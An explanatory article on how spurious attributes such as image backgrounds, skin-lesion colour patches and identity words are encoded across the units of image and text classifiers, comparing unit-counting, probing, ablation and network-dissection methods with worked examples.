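# How Widely Spurious Attributes Are Spread Across the Units of Vision and Language Classifiers

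## What does it mean for a unit to encode a spurious attribute?

A classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs into classes, such as birds by type, skin lesions by diagnosis, or online comments by whether they are abusive. Training adjusts the network until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples, but does not restrict it to the properties that define each class. If most photographs of ducks show water, then water helps to predict "duck". A spurious attribute is a property, like water in this case, that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. A core attribute is a property that belongs to the class itself, such as the duck's bill. Researchers call reliance on spurious attributes "shortcut learning".

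A network computes with a fixed set of numerical units, and it might encode a spurious attribute in a handful of them or faintly in hundreds. This difference matters in practice because several proposed repairs work by switching units off.

### One image's path through a classifier

A ResNet-50, a widely used image network, receives a photograph of a gull over a lake as a grid of pixels, usually 224 by 224, with three colour values each. The first layer slides small filters across the grid. Each filter produces a channel, an activation map whose numbers are high where the filter's pattern (an edge, say) occurs and low elsewhere. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, and so on through some fifty layers, while the maps grow coarser and the patterns more complex. Each channel counts as one unit, which researchers also call a "neuron" or "filter".

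At the end the network averages each of its last 2,048 maps down to a single number. These 2,048 numbers are the penultimate layer, and they are all that the final step has to go on. That step, the classification head, gives every class a score by multiplying each unit's value z by a weight w and adding up:

score = b + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₂₀₄₈z₂₀₄₈

Each class has its own weights and its own constant b, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. A text classifier differs mostly in how it handles its input. It splits a comment into words or pieces of words, turns each into a list of numbers, and mixes information between positions layer by layer. It also ends with one list of unit values and a head that weights them.

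### Three spurious attributes

Waterbirds, the standard test case for image backgrounds, is an artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. The water scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of each class appears on the matching background, while the test set splits each class evenly between the two backgrounds.

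A spurious correlation arose by accident in the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) archive of skin lesion photographs. Some of the photographs show an elliptical coloured patch, used for colour calibration, beside the lesion. The patch has nothing to do with cancer, but Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, found it in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

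Label and spurious attribute together divide each dataset into four groups. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, give these sizes:

| Dataset | Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird on land | 3,518 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | landbird on water | 185 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds | waterbird on land | 55 | 642 |
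| Waterbirds | waterbird on water | 1,037 | 642 |
| ISIC | benign, no patch | 6,314 | 3,158 |
| ISIC | benign, patch | 5,526 | 2,763 |
| ISIC | malignant, no patch | 1,571 | 821 |
| ISIC | malignant, patch | 0 | 821 |

Many papers use slightly different Waterbirds counts. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, list group sizes of 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057, with the same total of 4,795. The counts differ because 21 birds were relabeled from waterbird to landbird, probably as a correction. *MaskTune* (2022) reported that some landbirds with confusingly similar species names were mislabeled, and it provided a corrected dataset.

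In Waterbirds, the background is informative both ways, since water suggests a waterbird and land a landbird. In ISIC, a patch indicates that the image is benign, but the absence of a patch is only weak evidence of malignancy: about 20% of the training images without a patch are malignant, against 12% of all training images. A network can therefore use the patch to identify some benign images, but it still needs the lesion to classify all the others. The archive contains no malignant images with patches, so Le and colleagues created this last group by inserting patches into malignant test images.

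In text, words that name a demographic group can also be spurious attributes. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) presents 1.8 million online comments that people rated for toxicity, meaning rudeness or disrespect that would make someone leave a discussion. Raters judged 8.00% of all comments toxic, but 28.38% of those that mention homosexuality. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse. Borkan and colleagues measured this on an early version of Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, using simple template sentences. Given a randomly drawn pair of one harmless sentence containing "homosexual" and one toxic sentence without the word, the classifier gave the toxic sentence the higher toxicity score only 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. A later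 version, trained with added harmless examples containing identity words, reached 91%.

### What average accuracy hides

A classifier that uses only the background would get 4,555 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images right, or 95%. It would misclassify every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, but those two groups contain only 240 images, so they barely lower the average. Worst-group accuracy reveals this failure because it is the lowest accuracy in any group, which here is 0%.

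Real networks fail less completely, but on the same groups. The ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way had an average accuracy of 97.3% but only 60.0% on its worst group. It had classified every training image correctly, including those in rare groups, so the problem was poor generalization to new images. Average accuracy also depends on how the groups are weighted. A smaller ResNet-18 that Le and colleagues trained on Waterbirds scored 99%, 78%, 46% and 91% on the four groups, in the order of the table. Its average is about 96% when the groups are weighted as in the training set, but 84% on the test set, where backgrounds are evenly split. Its worst-group accuracy is 46% under either weighting. On ISIC, their ResNet-18 averaged 84%, but scored 37% on malignant lesions beside an inserted patch.

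Toxicity detection shows a gap of similar size. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that test models on data unlike their training data, includes online comments divided into 16 groups by toxicity label and the identity mentioned. A standard language model of the time had an average accuracy of 92.2% on these comments, but 56.0% on the worst group.

These figures are several years old, but *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) still describes toxicity classifiers as prone to link identity terms with harm because of skewed training data. Comparisons between groups need care because the groups may differ in more than the attribute. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), which examines large language models as hate-speech classifiers, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of non-hateful statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors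 for Black people involved slurs that members of the group have reclaimed, a kind of test item that exists for only some groups. With matched sentences, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval (0.2 to 7.8) that nearly includes zero. Gaps in missed hate speech, however, remained after matching.

### Present, decodable, used

A poor worst-group score shows that an attribute affects the answers, but not where the network encodes it. Saying that "the network encodes the background" can mean at least three different things about the network's internals.

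A unit encodes an attribute if its value shifts when the attribute changes and the rest of the input stays the same. In the Waterbirds training set, a unit that responded only to webbed feet would still have higher values on water scenes, even though it doesn't encode the background, because most webbed feet appear there. Only images that break this correlation can show whether a unit responds to the feet or the background. The minimum shift that counts as encoding is a convention, and published counts of such units depend on it.

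An attribute is decodable from a layer if a simple classifier trained on the layer's values, called a probe, can predict it. A probe can succeed even when each unit alone carries little information. Suppose that water raises each of 100 units by a fifth of that unit's normal random variation, and that the variations are independent. Guessing from one unit whether water is present is right about 54% of the time, while guessing from the sum of all 100 is right about 84% of the time, because the shifts add up faster than the noise.

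The third sense is use, and it concerns the head. Let δ be the amount by which a unit changes when land becomes water, and u the unit's weight for "waterbird" minus its weight for "landbird". The background then moves the decision by

u₁δ₁ + u₂δ₂ + … + u₂₀₄₈δ₂₀₄₈

This sum can be zero even when the individual shifts are large. If two units both rise by 1 when the background is water, and the head gives them weights of +1 and −1, a probe will identify the background from either unit without error, but the background will have no effect on the answer.

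Kirichenko and colleagues showed that a core attribute can be decodable from a network even when the network makes little use of it. They trained networks on images with a handwritten digit on top as the spurious attribute and, in one version, a coat or a dress below as the core one. When digit and garment always went together in training, the network scored 0% on the worst mismatched group, yet a probe on its last layer could still recover the garment with high accuracy. On Waterbirds, a network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, without retraining, when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network had already encoded the information about the bird, but its head had given the background too much weight.

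The same caution applies to a probe that finds a spurious attribute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, treats probes as evidence of what information a layer contains. Showing that a network uses the information requires changing something and observing the effect on the output. Nauta and colleagues changed the image. They pasted colour patches into images of malignant skin lesions, and their classifier then labelled as benign 69.5% of those it had diagnosed correctly. Filling the same area with artificial skin had no comparable effect, so the patch itself was responsible, rather than the loss of what it covered. Some of the effect may still come from how unusual the edited images look, because a second classifier, trained on images from which the patches had been removed, changed its answer in 33.5%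 of cases. An intervention on units applies the same logic inside the network, by silencing units while leaving the image unchanged.

### One unit, many units, shared units

A code is localized if one unit or a few carry an attribute, and distributed if many units each carry a little of it. Barez and colleagues trace the idea of distributed codes to 1986 work by Geoffrey Hinton and others. In either case, a unit may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things, such as forest and webbed feet.

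One explanation for polysemantic units is superposition, the storing of more features than there are units. (A feature here is any property of the input that the network represents.) It is easiest to see on paper. Draw two axes, one for the value of unit 1 and one for unit 2, each measured from the unit's average so that negative values are possible. Now draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre, spread evenly like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

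- long bill points to (1, 0);
- forest background points to (−0.5, 0.87);
- webbed feet points to (−0.5, −0.87).

Unit 1 reacts to all three features and unit 2 to two of them, but a later layer can still tell the features apart. It measures how far the current point lies along each arrow and treats negative results as zero. When only forest is in the picture, the forest reading is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become zero. Features that occur together interfere with each other because three features share two units, so forest plus a long bill gives each a reading of only 0.5.

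*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this trade-off in small networks. One network had to store five features of unequal importance in only two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions with little interference because they seldom occur together. If the same holds in real classifiers, we would expect an identity word, which few comments contain, to share its units more readily than a background, which every photograph has, but this extrapolates from very small models.

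A feature need not align with a single unit, even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that applying a function to each unit separately, such as one that sets negative values to zero, makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual units. The degree to which they do is called axis alignment. The main information channel of a transformer, the design behind most language models, has no such function, so its individual coordinates need not mean anything. Barez and colleagues add that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that polysemantic units, which respond to more than one thing, can also arise when a network has units to spare, so finding one does not prove that the network had too few units.

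The drawing also shows why silencing units is a poor way to remove the forest. Setting unit 2 to zero moves forest and webbed feet to the same point, (−0.5, 0), where no later layer can distinguish them. Setting unit 1 to zero removes the long bill but leaves three quarters of the forest reading. Erasing the forest arrow's own direction removes the forest and leaves the two bird features readable at three quarters of their strength, but that direction mixes both units, so this is no longer an operation on single units. Silencing units removes an attribute cleanly only if few units carry it and those units carry little else. It can fail even when units share no attributes, if the attribute is spread across many of them. In the example of the 100 faintly informative units, silencing ten lowers the accuracy of the guess only from 84% to 83%.

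## How can the units that encode an attribute be counted?

Researchers count the units that carry an attribute in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same layer even when applied correctly. An artificial example helps to compare these methods because the attribute's true spread is known by design.

### Two layers with the same accuracy

Suppose half the images in a set show water, and two layers have 100 units each. Each unit's value includes normally distributed noise that varies from image to image, independently of the other units. In the distributed layer, water raises every unit's value by 0.3 standard deviations of this noise. In the localized layer, water raises one unit's value by 3 standard deviations and doesn't affect the other 99.

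To guess from k units of the distributed layer whether an image shows water, one can add up their values and compare the sum with a cut-off. Water raises the sum by 0.3k, while the standard deviation of the sum is only √k, because independent variations partly cancel out. The averages with and without water are therefore 0.3√k standard deviations apart. With the cut-off halfway between them, the guess is right with probability

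Φ(0.15√k)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. This gives 56% for one unit, 68% for ten and 93% for all 100. Without ten of the units, the remaining 90 still give 92%. In the localized layer, the one shifted unit gives Φ(1.5), or 93%, by itself, and without it accuracy falls to 50%, which is chance. A probe on the full layer reaches 93% in both cases and so cannot distinguish them.

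### Measuring each unit separately

The simplest way to count these units is to compare each unit's average activation with and without the attribute, and include every unit whose difference is too large to be plausibly due to chance. The result depends heavily on the number of images. With 100 images, half of them with water, the difference in averages has a standard error of 0.2. A true shift of 0.3 is then only 1.5 standard errors, so about a third of the distributed layer's units pass a test at the usual 5% level. With 10,000 images, the standard error falls to 0.02 and all 100 units pass.

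A significance test also labels much weaker units as carriers. With 10,000 images, a shift of 0.1 is five standard errors, so in a layer of 100 units that each shift by this amount, nearly every unit would pass. Yet one of these units alone gives 52% accuracy, and all 100 together give 69%. In the localized layer, about five of the 99 unaffected units also pass by chance at the 5% level, unless the researcher corrects for the number of tests.

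In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) measured both significance and effect size in a real network, using its 512 penultimate units and about 22,000 images of 3,531 people. Gender had a significant effect on 71.5% of the units, but explained only 0.45% of a unit's variance on average and 4.1% at most. If the values follow bell curves, a typical unit alone would classify gender with about 53% accuracy, and the best unit with about 58%. All 512 units together classified the gender of 91.1% of the faces correctly, so this layer resembles the distributed one in the example.

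The figure of 71.5% is probably somewhat too high. Parde and colleagues treated the images as independent, although many show the same person, and the person's identity explained 69% of a typical unit's variance. Accidental differences between the women and men in the sample therefore look more significant than they are. The paper's benchmark for chance, 5% of units, is also too high, which makes the result look weaker than it is. Because the researchers had corrected for 512 tests, independent data would produce even one false positive in only about 5% of such layers.

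Effect sizes, unlike significance, do not grow with the number of images. One way to estimate them is to compare pairs of images that share the attribute and differ in everything else. Across many such pairs, the correlation between a unit's values on the two images equals the share of the unit's variance that the attribute explains. This share is 0.02 for each unit of the distributed layer and 0.69 for the shifted unit of the localized layer.

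Other methods for images use the position of the attribute. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the areas where a unit is most active with regions that people had labelled, and counted the unit as a detector if the overlap (IoU) exceeded 0.04. It considers only the strongest 0.5% of a unit's activations, so it can easily miss a faint shift across the whole range. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) computed an attribution map for each unit and subtracted the map's average over the background from its average over the bird. This measures which pixels influence the unit, but a unit that depends on background pixels doesn't necessarily distinguish water from land, since it might react to brightness in general.

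### Measuring groups of units

Another way to count the units is to find the smallest group from which a probe can predict the attribute with a chosen accuracy. In the localized layer, one unit is enough for any target up to 93%. In the distributed layer, the probe needs 13 units to reach 70%, 32 to reach 80% and 73 to reach 90%.

All units of the distributed layer are equally good, but in a real layer the result depends on which ones the researcher picks. Ten units can be chosen from 100 in about 17 trillion ways, so researchers usually score the units one by one and keep the highest-scoring ones, as *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a study of k-sparse probes in language models, describes. If the ranking is poor, the attribute will seem more widely spread than it is.

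The type of probe matters too. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) combined several rankings with two types of probe. In some cases, one type was more accurate with randomly ordered neurons than the other was with its own top-ranked neurons. A fair comparison of rankings therefore has to use the same probe for all of them.

Tests that keep or remove units also start from a ranking. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to predict properties of words, such as part of speech, from the neurons of a translation or language model. They kept the neurons at the top or bottom of the ranking and set all others to zero. They then measured accuracy with the classifier unchanged and after retraining it on the remaining neurons.

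Retraining makes a difference because setting units to zero can lower accuracy by more than the lost information explains. Suppose the units in the distributed layer average one standard deviation above zero. Setting ten of them to zero lowers every sum by about 10 but leaves the cut-off unchanged. Accuracy drops to 82%, even though the other 90 units contain enough information for 92%. Retraining the classifier would avoid this problem by adjusting the cut-off, as would replacing the ten units with their average values instead of zero.

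Tests on a separate classifier, or probe, cannot show which neurons the model itself uses, so Dalvi and colleagues also zeroed neurons inside the translation model and measured how much its translations worsened. Antverg and Belinkov found that the neurons that help a probe only partly overlap with those that a language model uses.

### Redundancy

So far, the random variation of each unit has been independent of the others. In a real layer, a bright image might raise many units at once. Suppose that every pair of units in the distributed layer has a correlation of 0.1, while water still raises each unit by 0.3. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations of the sum, becomes

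0.3√k / √(1 + 0.1(k − 1))

One unit still gives 56% accuracy, but ten now give 63% and all 100 only 68%. Adding more units of the same kind would not raise accuracy above about 68%, because the variation they share does not cancel out. Removing ten of the 100 lowers accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The layer is redundant because every unit carries the attribute but most add almost nothing to what the others provide.

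Neuroscientists have studied the same effect in brains. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, recorded several hundred neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice that watched moving stripes. They modelled the information in N neurons as

I = 1 / (1/(cN) + 1/I∞)

where c is the contribution of each neuron before redundancy sets in and I∞ is the ceiling for very large groups. The correlated layer above follows the same formula if information means the squared distance between the averages. Kafashan and colleagues estimated that tens of thousands of neurons, out of hundreds of thousands in the area, would hold 95% of the information about the direction of movement, although most neurons carry some of it. They also warn against judging redundancy by the percentage of correct guesses, which levels off even when the neurons vary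 independently.

Correlated units are not always redundant. If water raised half of the 100 correlated units and lowered the other half, subtracting the second half from the first would cancel the shared variation, and accuracy would reach 94%. In *The Effect of Correlated Neuronal Firing and Neuronal Heterogeneity on Population Coding*, Zohar, Shackleton and colleagues (2013) simulated groups of neurons based on recordings from guinea pigs. When the neurons were identical, even weak correlations imposed a ceiling on accuracy, but when they were as varied as the recorded ones, the accuracy of a suitable linear readout kept growing with the size of the group. *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise* proves more generally that, for samples from one fixed population, a ceiling exists exactly when some of the shared variation moves the neurons in the same pattern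 as the signal does.

Image classifiers also seem to be highly redundant. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) trained probes on a random fifth of the units in a ResNet-50's penultimate layer, about 410 of 2,048. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the probes came within 5% of the full layer's accuracy. The researchers define redundancy as the share of units that one can discard at random while keeping a chosen fraction of the full accuracy. A layer's redundancy depends on the task. With the fraction set at 90%, they could discard 90% of the ResNet-50's units for CIFAR-10, but only 20% for a task with 102 kinds of flowers.

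Accuracy alone leaves some doubt about this conclusion, for the reason Kafashan and colleagues give. If 100 independent units each shifted by 0.8, together they would give almost 100% accuracy, and a random 20 of them would still give 96%, even with no redundancy in the strict sense. Nanda and colleagues provide better evidence with a second measurement, which shows that two random groups of units, if large enough, represent the similarities between images in much the same way.

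### Thresholds and random units

For a fair comparison, consider a redundant layer that also reaches 93% with all 100 units. Water raises each unit by 1.5 standard deviations, and every pair has a correlation of 0.24. Applied to the three layers, with retraining after each removal, the methods give these results:

| Measurement | Distributed | Localized | Redundant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units with a significant shift (10,000 images, corrected for 100 tests) | 100 | 1 | 100 |
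| Fewest units for 90% accuracy | 73 | 1 | 8 |
| Accuracy of the best single unit | 56% | 93% | 77% |
| Accuracy with only the top ten units | 68% | 93% | 91% |
| Accuracy with only ten random units (average) | 68% | 54% | 91% |
| Accuracy without the top ten units | 92% | 50% | 93% |
| Accuracy without ten random units (average) | 92% | 89% | 93% |

The distributed and redundant layers give similar results when ten units are removed, but different results when only ten are kept. The rows for random units are just as important, because any ten units in the redundant layer do as well as the top ten. Without those rows, a researcher who kept the top ten and reached 91% might conclude that these ten are special. The top ten clearly differ from random units only in the localized layer.

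Lists of neurons can also overlap by chance. Antverg and Belinkov calculate that two random selections of 100 neurons from a layer of 768 share 13 on average, so an overlap of 13 between the top 100 neurons for two attributes would not be evidence of a link between the attributes.

Several rows would change with a different threshold. Reaching 80% accuracy instead of 90% takes 32 units in the distributed layer and two in the redundant layer. No number of units is enough to reach 95% in any of the three layers. Bau and colleagues found that changing the IoU threshold changes how many units count as detectors, although the order of the networks they compared stayed stable. Counts made with the same threshold can therefore be used to compare networks, even if their absolute values mean little.

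In some studies, the threshold alone determines the count. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) studies how a language model for code represents Python constructs such as the "for" loop. It defines the carriers of each construct as the 5% of neurons with the strongest response, or 7,373 of 147,456. The count would be the same for a construct that the model had never learned.

Wilam therefore tested whether the response was real and whether the model needed the carrier neurons. Wilam first shuffled the labels that separated prompts containing the construct from prompts containing only its word in another role. For a typical construct, the real response was 10.7 times the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. Wilam then set the carriers to zero and compared the effect with that of zeroing 200 random sets of the same size. At the end of the main training phase, zeroing the carriers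 raised the loss (a measure of prediction error) by a median of 0.40 more than zeroing random sets did, which corresponds to a probability about one third lower for the correct next word or symbol. The carriers had a larger effect than the average random set for 14 of 16 constructs. Probe accuracy would have been a poor guide here because its median was at least 99.8% at every stage Wilam probed after the start of training.

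### Rotating the layer

Researchers rotate the whole layer to test whether single units are the right thing to count, since comparing some units with others cannot show this. A rotation replaces the 100 units with 100 mixtures of them and preserves all distances between images. In the localized layer, a random rotation turns the shift of 3 on one unit into shifts of typically 3/√100 = 0.3, up or down, on all the mixtures. The layer then looks like the distributed layer, and a probe on all 100 mixtures still reaches 93%. If a real layer had just as many good detectors after a random rotation as before, its units would be no more meaningful than any other set of axes.

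The rotation also provides a benchmark for how accurate the best unit in a layer could be by chance. The best of the 100 random mixtures typically shifts by about 0.8, which is enough for 66% accuracy. If the best of the layer's 100 units also reaches 66%, it is therefore no more accurate than the best random mixture.

In some networks, the axes are arbitrary. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) gives the example of two linear layers in a row. Rotating the output of the first layer and building the reverse rotation into the second leaves the network's answers unchanged but changes what each unit between the layers stands for. A function that acts on each neuron separately prevents this, so Gurnee and colleagues measured their neurons immediately after such a function.

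Experiments on trained networks show that single units often match concepts better than random mixtures of units do, but by varying amounts. Bau and colleagues rotated a layer of 256 units in AlexNet, an early image classifier. The rotation preserved all of the layer's information, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

In language models, the original units have a smaller advantage over random rotations. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested the main information channel of 12 models with up to 3 billion parameters. For features such as grammatical correctness or the pleasantness of a word, they selected the unit that correlated most strongly with the feature, then measured the correlation again on new examples. This correlation was on average 0.02 to 0.05 higher for the original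 units than for random rotations, and the original units did better in 9 to 12 of the 12 models, depending on the feature. In every model, probes also concentrated their weights on fewer units before the rotation than after it.

De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation that best aligned the axes with the features. This rotation outperformed the original units in all 12 models, and the gap was much larger than the one between the original units and random mixtures. A few well-chosen mixtures would capture a feature better than single units do, so counting single units in this channel can make the feature seem more widely spread than it is. The researchers add that in image networks the original axes are much closer to the best rotation.

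## How many concepts does one unit respond to, and how many units does one concept need?

Single units in an image classifier match concepts better than random mixtures of units do. But research since 2017, mostly on networks that recognise objects or scenes, has found little support for the idea that each unit responds to only one concept, or that each concept needs only one unit. If both were true, anyone who wanted to remove the concept of water from such a network could find its unit and switch it off.

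### Labelling a unit by where it is active

Bau and colleagues introduced network dissection, which labels each unit with the concept whose outline best fits the unit's activation. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes the method in full. The method needs images in which the concepts are already marked, so the researchers merged five existing collections into a dataset called Broden. Broden has more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, textures, object parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels cover the whole image.

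The network processes every image, and the researchers record each unit's activation map. For each unit, they find the value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed, counting all positions in all images. The maps are much coarser than the images, so they enlarge each map to full size by interpolating between neighbouring values, then mark the pixels above the threshold. They compare this mask with the outline of every concept, adding up pixels over all images that have labels of the same category:

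IoU = (pixels in both mask and outline) / (pixels in at least one of them)

The unit receives the label with the highest IoU, and it counts as a detector if this exceeds 0.04.

Suppose a dataset has 10 million pixels, so a unit's mask covers 50,000 of them. Grass covers 200,000 pixels, and 20,000 of these lie inside the mask. The IoU is 20,000 / 230,000, or 0.087, which is more than twice the cut-off. The unit therefore counts as a grass detector, even though 60% of its mask lies outside the grass and it misses 90% of the grass.

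Large concepts have the opposite problem. If sky covers 1.5 million of the pixels, a unit whose entire mask lies on sky has an IoU of 50,000 / 1,500,000, or 0.033, which is too low to count as a detector. When a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, no concept that covers more than 12.5% of them can have a detector. The exact limit varies because the sums leave out some images, but the method is clearly biased against attributes that fill much of a picture, as backgrounds often do.

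Zhou and colleagues also asked people to judge the labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Raters found 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer, conv5, interpretable. Raters who saw the image patches that most activated these units accepted 71% of the labels from dissection and 91% of the labels written by other people. For texture units, they accepted only 39% of dissection's labels but 96% of the human ones. A count of texture units based on dissection therefore includes many units whose labels people would reject.

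### Nine units for one texture

MIT CSAIL, which developed the method, has published the label of every unit in several networks. One list covers the 256 conv5 units of an AlexNet trained to predict the sounds that accompany video frames. Only 48 units pass the cut-off, and they share 21 concepts. Nine of these are labelled "banded", and another ten units have "banded" as their best label but score below the cut-off. Five more detectors are labelled "lined" and three "striped", so this layer has 9, 17 or more units for stripes, depending on which labels and scores one accepts.

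MIT CSAIL lists 99 detectors for 61 concepts in a conv5 layer trained on scenes. Only two units detect "banded", but six detect "tree" and five detect "grass", so objects and backgrounds can also have several units each. The best unit for "sky" falls just short of the 0.04 threshold, as expected from the bias against large concepts.

Zhou and colleagues usually report the number of different concepts, which they call unique detectors, rather than the number of units. This is a reasonable measure of a layer's variety, but it counts nine "banded" units as one. Counting units is not ideal either, because units that share a label may not be interchangeable. The nine units might respond to bands of different widths or directions, which Broden doesn't label separately.

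Both counts also depend on how the network was built and trained. Zhou and colleagues widened conv5 from 256 to 768 units in a version of AlexNet with a simpler final part, and found many more unique detectors at about the same accuracy. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, clearly reduced the number of detectors, even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

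The researchers suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training. In the earlier AlexNet experiment, the number of unique detectors fell steadily as the angle of rotation grew, and a full random rotation removed 80% of them. Rotation made little difference to accuracy after retraining. When the researchers retrained the later layers of a similar network, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one.

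Judging a unit by its top images alone can be misleading. For the concept "head", the images that most activated one rotated axis, a mixture of units, seemed as consistent as those for the best single unit. Only the IoU over the whole dataset showed that the mixture was worse.

### Combining units

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much better a network's units detect a concept together than alone. They used the Broden images and, for most tests, an AlexNet trained on ImageNet (1.2 million photographs of 1,000 kinds of objects). The first task was segmentation, or marking the pixels that belong to a concept. For each of 682 concepts, they learned one weight per unit and added up the weighted on-off masks from dissection. The second task was classification, or deciding whether a concept appears anywhere in an image. They averaged each activation map to a single number and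 trained a linear probe on the averages for each of 1,189 concepts.

They then compared the learned combinations with the best single unit on separate images. The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination was at least as good:

| AlexNet layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
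| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A linear combination can always match the best single unit by giving all others a weight of zero, so the remaining concepts are cases where training failed rather than concepts that belong to one unit. Fong and Vedaldi found that most of them had very few example images or covered tiny areas. In conv5, 103 of the 133 classification failures had at most 20 positive training images.

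To find out how many units a concept needs, the researchers ranked the conv5 units by the size of their weights, kept only the top ones and retrained. In classification, accuracy stopped improving at around 50 of the 256 units for most categories of concepts, but at around 15 for scenes. In segmentation, performance peaked at 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours.

These numbers are averages over many concepts and do not measure how many units carry information about each. Segmentation of materials and parts became worse with more than 8 units. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this to unstable learning, since additional units cannot remove information. The study also reports no comparison with randomly chosen units. If conv5 is as redundant as the ResNet-50 layer that Nanda and colleagues studied, 50 random units might do nearly as well as the top 50. The difference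 between categories is more informative. Scenes, the kind of attribute that a background provides, need fewer units than most objects by this measure, at least for detecting that they are present.

Fong and Vedaldi also measured how many concepts share a unit by counting the concepts for which each unit was the best single one. About 15% of conv1 units were the best for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a similar share were the best for at least 30 in classification. Some sharing is unavoidable because conv1 has only 64 units, so each unit averages 10.7 concepts in segmentation and 18.6 in classification. But the concepts were spread unevenly, and in most layers many units were never the best for any concept.

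A unit can be the best one for several concepts without being polysemantic. One conv5 unit marked sheep, horses and cows, but it seems to respond to farm animals' torsos, which Broden does not label. The best unit for a concept can also be unreliable. In many images of dogs, the best "dog" unit had an IoU of exactly zero, often because none of its activations reached the threshold.

Despite these problems, single-unit scores were a useful guide to the combinations. For 82% of the concepts in conv5, units with a higher IoU tended to receive a larger positive weight. Combinations improved on single units by a factor of two to four in networks trained on labels and five to six in networks trained without them, so concepts appear to be more widely distributed in networks trained without labels.

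### Describing a unit with a formula

One-word labels can hide differences between units. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, labelled the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. With one-word labels, as in dissection, only 42% of the detected concepts applied to a single unit. Each concept applied to 2.6 units on average, and "pool table" applied to 15.

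The researchers also studied a language model trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They described the units of its penultimate layer by the words and parts of speech in each sentence, and by how many words the two sentences share. Of the detected concepts, 39% belonged to only one unit each, and the average was 3.3 units per concept.

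Mu and Andreas then allowed formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. Trying every formula is impractical, so they used beam search, which starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. The one-word label for unit 106 of the vision network is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its formula of length ten includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts but excludes football fields, and has an IoU of 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general.

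Formulas make the units look far more specialised. With up to three concepts per formula, 97% of the vision formulas were unique to one unit, and with up to ten, all of them were. In the language model, 86% were unique at length three. However, the 1,105 concepts available for the vision network can form more than a billion formulas of length three, so 512 units would rarely get the same one even if many of them did nearly the same thing.

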